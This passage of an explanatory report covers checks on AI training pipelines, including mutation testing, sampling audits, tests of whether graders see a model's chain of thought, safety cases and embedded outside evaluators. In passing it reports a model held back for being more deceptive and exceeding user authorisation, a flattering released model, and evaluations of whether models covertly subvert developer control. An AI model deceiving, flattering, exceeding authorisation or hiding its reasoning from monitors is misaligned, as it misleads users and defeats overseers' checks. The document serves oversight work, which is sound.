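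None of these arrangements lets an engineer at one company warn engineers at the others about a near miss without the employer's approval. Such warnings would probably be useful, since Anthropic began looking for break-ins during its security tests only after OpenAI disclosed an incident. If someone had noticed Anthropic's earliest known case in January 2026 and reported it to a neutral body, Irregular's other clients could have checked their tests before they had incidents of their own. But nobody noticed that case at the time, and a reporting system helps only with errors that someone has noticed.

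## Tests of technical checks on code, training and evaluations

Some checks can find errors that nobody has noticed, and they don't become less effective when developers are tired. But someone still has to decide what to check for, and can get that wrong.

### Checks before a training run

Data validation compares each record with a schema, which specifies the fields the data must contain and the values each field may take. A schema that capped test scores below 99 would have rejected the records that misled most of Ferman and Finamor's applicants, in which 99 stood for a missing score. A similar limit on configuration values could have stopped the 12T communication buffer in Colossal-AI. But validation only detects values that are impossible or unusual. A photograph of a cat with the label "dog" passes, because "dog" is a permitted label.

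Another check is to train the network on a tiny batch of about eight examples. A large network should be able to memorise them, so its loss should fall almost to zero. If it doesn't, the developer knows within minutes that there is a bug, such as a wrong sign in the loss. Developers can also check the loss before training. An untrained language model should assign about the same probability to every token, which gives a loss of about $\ln V$ for a vocabulary of $V$ tokens. For GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, that is 10.8, and a very different number suggests a fault.

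A network can memorise wrong labels just as easily as right ones, so the tiny-batch test doesn't reveal them. It also misses leakage between training and test data. It probably wouldn't have caught OpenAI's reversed reward in 2019, because the model was successfully learning the wrong goal. A better test for that fault would have been to run the complete reward code on one passage that labellers liked and one they hated, and to stop if the second scored higher.

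Breck, Cai and colleagues at Google (2017) collected 28 checks in *The ML Test Score*, seven each for data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. A check earns half a point if someone runs it by hand and documents it, and a full point if it runs automatically. The final score is the lowest of the four subtotals, so a team can't make up for unmonitored systems with well-tested data. However, the score measures which checks a team runs, not how many faults those checks find, so an automated test that could never fail would still earn a full point.

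### Planting faults to test the tests

Mutation testing can expose such useless tests. A tool makes a small change to a program, such as replacing a plus with a minus, and runs the tests again. Testers call the altered program a mutant and say the tests "kill" it if at least one fails. If someone reverses the sign of a reward on purpose and every test still passes, the tests would presumably miss an accidental reversal too.

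Neural networks complicate this because two training runs of the same correct program produce slightly different models. Testers therefore train each version several times and check whether the mutants do worse by more than chance would explain. Humbatova and colleagues, who compiled the taxonomy of real faults, based a tool called DeepCrime on such faults. Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025) report in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* that DeepCrime's designers proposed 35 kinds of change and implemented 24. The changes include wrong labels, missing data and an unsuitable learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters.

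DeepCrime inserts faults before training, so every mutant needs a new training run. Other tools save time by altering the parameters of a trained model. One of them, MuFF, generates mutants about 61 times as fast as DeepCrime, but developers' errors rarely resemble a few altered parameters.

Ahmed and colleagues tested which kind of mutant is more like a real fault. They took real faults with known repairs from four public collections and left out those that crash the program. For each fault, they trained the faulty program, the repaired program and mutants of the repaired program several times, then compared which test inputs exposed the fault and which exposed the mutants. Leaving aside the randomness of training, let $M$ be the inputs that expose a mutant and $F$ those that expose the real fault. The two measures are then

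$$\text{coupling} = \frac{|M \cap F|}{|M|}, \qquad \text{similarity} = \frac{|M \cap F|}{|M \cup F|}$$

If 40 inputs expose the mutant, 100 expose the real fault and 30 expose both, the coupling is 75% (30 of 40) and the similarity is 27% (30 of the 110 that expose either). Tests that catch this mutant would probably catch the real fault too, but 70 inputs expose the real fault without exposing the mutant.

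Mutants from before training scored significantly higher on both measures. This makes sense, because real errors in data or code also come before training, and the model adapts to them. But these mutants are also expensive because they require retraining the model, and no company will repeat a months-long run to find out whether its tests detect a few thousand wrong labels. A company could plant the faults in small trial runs, but a fault that is obvious in a small model may be hard to see in a large one, or the reverse.

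Such studies also use a narrow selection of real faults. Ahmed and colleagues cite earlier work in which only 3.48% of GitHub issues and 2.93% of Stack Overflow posts about deep-learning faults were reproducible. DeepCrime plants one fault at a time, while real programs often contain several. A high mutation score is therefore good evidence that tests catch familiar faults, but weaker evidence that they will catch new ones.

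### Finding the cause

A failed test often doesn't show what caused the failure. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2025) compares tools for identifying the fault in a neural-network program. Some monitor training for warning signs, and others check the program against fixed rules. The benchmark combined 25 planted faults with reproduced real ones, including wrong loss functions, learning rates and numbers of training rounds.

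No specialised tool had an average recall above 0.31, so even the best one named less than a third of the listed faults on average. Precision, the share of a tool's diagnoses that were right, was at most 0.23. But the answer key was too strict, because it left out other repairs that could work. For example, a model that learns too slowly may recover with either a higher learning rate or more training, and a tool that suggested more training would be marked wrong if the key listed only the higher learning rate. When Kim and colleagues searched for alternative repairs and accepted those too, the best recall rose to 0.61.

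GPT-4 had an average recall of 0.91. The right comparison is probably 0.61 rather than 0.31, because Kim and colleagues report that GPT-4 improved on the second-best tool by 44%. That is still a large lead for a general-purpose model over tools built for the job, and GPT-4 is now several generations old.

The result does not mean that a language model would find nine in ten faults in a company's training code. Every program in the benchmark was faulty, so the recall figure doesn't measure how often GPT-4 would raise a false alarm about a sound one. GPT-4 answered with a list of possible causes, which the researchers matched to fault types by hand, and a longer list is more likely to include the right one. The real faults came from public sources that GPT-4 may have seen in training. Most importantly, the benchmark's faults made a model perform measurably worse, while a fault that lets a grader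 read a model's reasoning may not.

### Audits by random sample

For a fault like that, someone can inspect a random sample of what the graders receive. If a share $q$ of episodes is faulty, and the inspector recognises each faulty one with probability $s$, the chance that $n$ samples reveal nothing is

$$P(\text{miss}) = (1 - qs)^n$$

| Faulty episodes | Share the inspector recognises | Chance that 100 samples reveal nothing | Samples for a 95% chance of detection |
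|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | All | 0.02% | 36 |
| 8% | Half | 1.7% | 74 |
| 0.01% | All | 99% | about 30,000 |
| 0.01% | Half | 99.5% | about 60,000 |

The first two rows support Redwood Research's view that a sample of 100 episodes would probably have caught the exposed reasoning, which occurred in 8% of Anthropic's episodes. Even a fairly inattentive inspector would very likely have found it. A check of the same size would almost certainly have missed the smaller error in Opus 4.6, which affected less than 0.01% of samples.

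The half in the table represents random inattention, where an inspector who overlooks one faulty episode may well catch the next. The fault is much more likely to be missed if half of all inspectors don't know that graders shouldn't see the reasoning. Those inspectors will approve every sample, so the chance that an inspector picked at random misses the 8% fault is about 50%, whether the sample size is a hundred or a million. Telling inspectors what to look for would take less work than enlarging the sample.

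A team can also choose its samples better. Redwood suggests focusing some audits on the most influential parts of training, such as the end, where the smaller error in Opus 4.6 was concentrated. If faulty episodes made up 0.01% of a run and all fell in its last 1%, they would be 1% of that last part, and about 300 samples from it would give a 95% chance of finding one. If a fault affects every episode in one training environment, a single sample from each environment is enough. But before the first large run, a team may not have a representative set of environments to sample from.

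### Changing only the chain of thought

A program can check far more episodes than a person can. Redwood proposes taking random trajectories, changing the chain of thought and nothing else, and checking whether the reward changes. With $x$ for the task, $c$ for the original reasoning, $c'$ for the altered reasoning and $y$ for the answer, the test calculates

$$\Delta = r(x, c', y) - r(x, c, y)$$

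The audit by Cowgill and colleagues used the same idea, changing only the gender on a job application. If the grader can't see the reasoning and always gives the same input the same score, $\Delta$ is zero. Many graders are language models whose scores vary on the same input, so the developer also has to score unchanged trajectories twice and check whether $\Delta$ varies more than those repeated scores do.

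Small effects are hard to detect this way. Redwood Research's review of OpenAI's disclosure describes a hypothetical grader whose score usually doesn't depend on the reasoning but shifts by one point out of ten in 1% of cases. If the shifts all go in the same direction, the average change is 0.01 points. If repeated scores typically differ by about one point, detecting that change at three standard errors would take about 90,000 pairs. The choice of $c'$ also matters, because a score that doesn't change with a paraphrase may change a lot with a sentence in which the model admits to cheating.

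Testing for access would be simpler than testing for influence. A developer could insert a meaningless, unique string into the reasoning and search everything the grader receives for that string. One match would prove the exposure, even if the string had no effect on the grade. The search would fail if another program summarised the reasoning before passing it on, so it makes sense to run both tests. Redwood thinks Anthropic would have needed a couple of person-weeks to build a process that catches faulty environments fairly reliably before training.

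Redwood thinks the automated system OpenAI used to scan its past training runs may well solve this problem at OpenAI. But we can't infer how many faults the system missed from those it found, and Redwood's review gives no miss rate. OpenAI could measure one by borrowing from mutation testing. It would deliberately expose the reasoning in different ways in several test environments, then count how many of these faults the scan detects.

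### Proofs and their assumptions

The altered-reasoning test covers only the trajectories someone tries. Formal verification could in principle prove that $r(x,c,y) = r(x,c',y)$ for all $c$ and $c'$, at least if the code that prepares the grader's input is simple enough.

Proofs can prevent bugs in compilers, which translate source code into instructions for a processor. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) generated random C programs, compiled each with several compilers and looked for differing results. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. The developers of one compiler, CompCert, had proved that its central stages preserve a program's meaning. The team spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert and found none of the middle-stage errors they had found in every other compiler.

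They did find faults elsewhere in CompCert. Some were in the first stage, which its developers had not verified. Another arose because CompCert's mathematical description of one processor put no limit on the size of a certain number. The developers had assumed that the next program in the chain would reject any number that was too big. It did, so the result was an error message instead of a silently wrong program. If it had accepted the number, the output would have been wrong even though the proof was still valid.

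Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) found the same pattern in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. They examined three systems that coordinate several computers and found 16 bugs, none of them in the verified protocols. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the protocols to the network and the operating system, three in the specifications, and two in the verification tools. Proof had evidently removed one class of error, and the remaining bugs were where people had made assumptions about the world outside the proof.

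A proof that the grader never receives the chain of thought would also rest on a weak assumption, that all the reasoning is in the chain of thought. Redwood notes that Claude models sometimes reason in the answer, which the grader has to read. Nobody can yet write a specification for "helpful" or "honest" that would let a developer prove that a reward is correct.

### OpenAI's safety cases

A safety case makes such assumptions explicit. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and traces its use to safety-critical industries. For example, a developer might claim that training gave the model no incentive to hide its reasoning, support the claim with the results of an audit and a scan, and state the assumption that no reasoning reached the grader by another route.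 A reviewer can then challenge that assumption. But the people writing the argument usually want the project to go ahead, which invites confirmation bias.

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published initial guidelines for safety cases in reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, they cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Several would address errors described earlier:

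- AI agents and people both check training data, and graders penalise attempts to exploit the test environment.
- Automated graders cannot see the chain of thought.
- Developers attack their own isolated environments to find gaps.
- Developers store records of what agents did in a form that nobody can later alter.
- A live monitor alerts someone on call and can pause a run automatically.

The last of these is close to the Andon cord that OpenAI's researchers proposed in 2019, but it works even when no labeller is awake. The guidelines don't cover the use of models inside the company or by the public. OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

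Shortly afterwards, the blogger thezvi wrote in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that OpenAI was attempting to implement the proposal and that full implementation would be a great improvement. By 18 November, OpenAI was reporting progress. It said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases, that a model needs a safety review before moving to each new stage, and that it considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. Its Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions, which leaves open how often it does.

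This is the company's own account, so it is better evidence that the process exists than that it works. One encouraging sign is that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and went beyond what users had authorised. In 2025 it had released the flattering GPT-4o despite its testers' unease. On 30 November, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI proposed that all developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. It gave the competitive disadvantage of its own pause in September as a reason for common standards.

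### Outside evaluators

Someone without a stake in the release can check whether a safety case is sound. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised evaluators "employee-like access". Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* reported that OpenAI also planned to have outsiders assess its safety cases for training, internal use and public release.

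On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team this kind of access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. A month later, OpenAI announced its first phase, with four organisations, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

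| Evaluator | Subject | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic may redact some information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | OpenAI approves which staff it can speak to freely |
| METR at OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower scope than METR had proposed |
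| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Pre-approved models, documents and researchers |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The subjects come mostly from ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and several of the limits come from Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Mother Jones' parent company has sued OpenAI. The pilots are also short. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists a duration of six weeks, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four months for a team of six.

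On these terms, Anthropic has come closer to meeting its pledge than OpenAI has to meeting Altman's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of organisations but concludes that the pilots don't meet the promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

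Von Arx's objection is strong where human error is concerned, because documents record what a team intended to do. A misunderstanding like the one between Anthropic and Irregular about internet access is more likely to show up in messages, or in a conversation with an engineer nobody thought to put on a list.

Even when an assessor has full access, the public may not be able to check the result. On 5 November METR published its first assessment under the new arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI is speeding up research at the company. METR states that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the information could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted,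 and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

Time also limits what outside researchers can check. According to Mother Jones, those who investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face incident had six days on site. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated as significantly worse than human researchers'. Apollo has four months, which should allow more careful work. It plans to assess four claims, including that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control and that any reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable. Accidental grading of the chain of thought would be relevant to both of these claims.

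Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentions a fault that doesn't appear in the records, and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may only report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.
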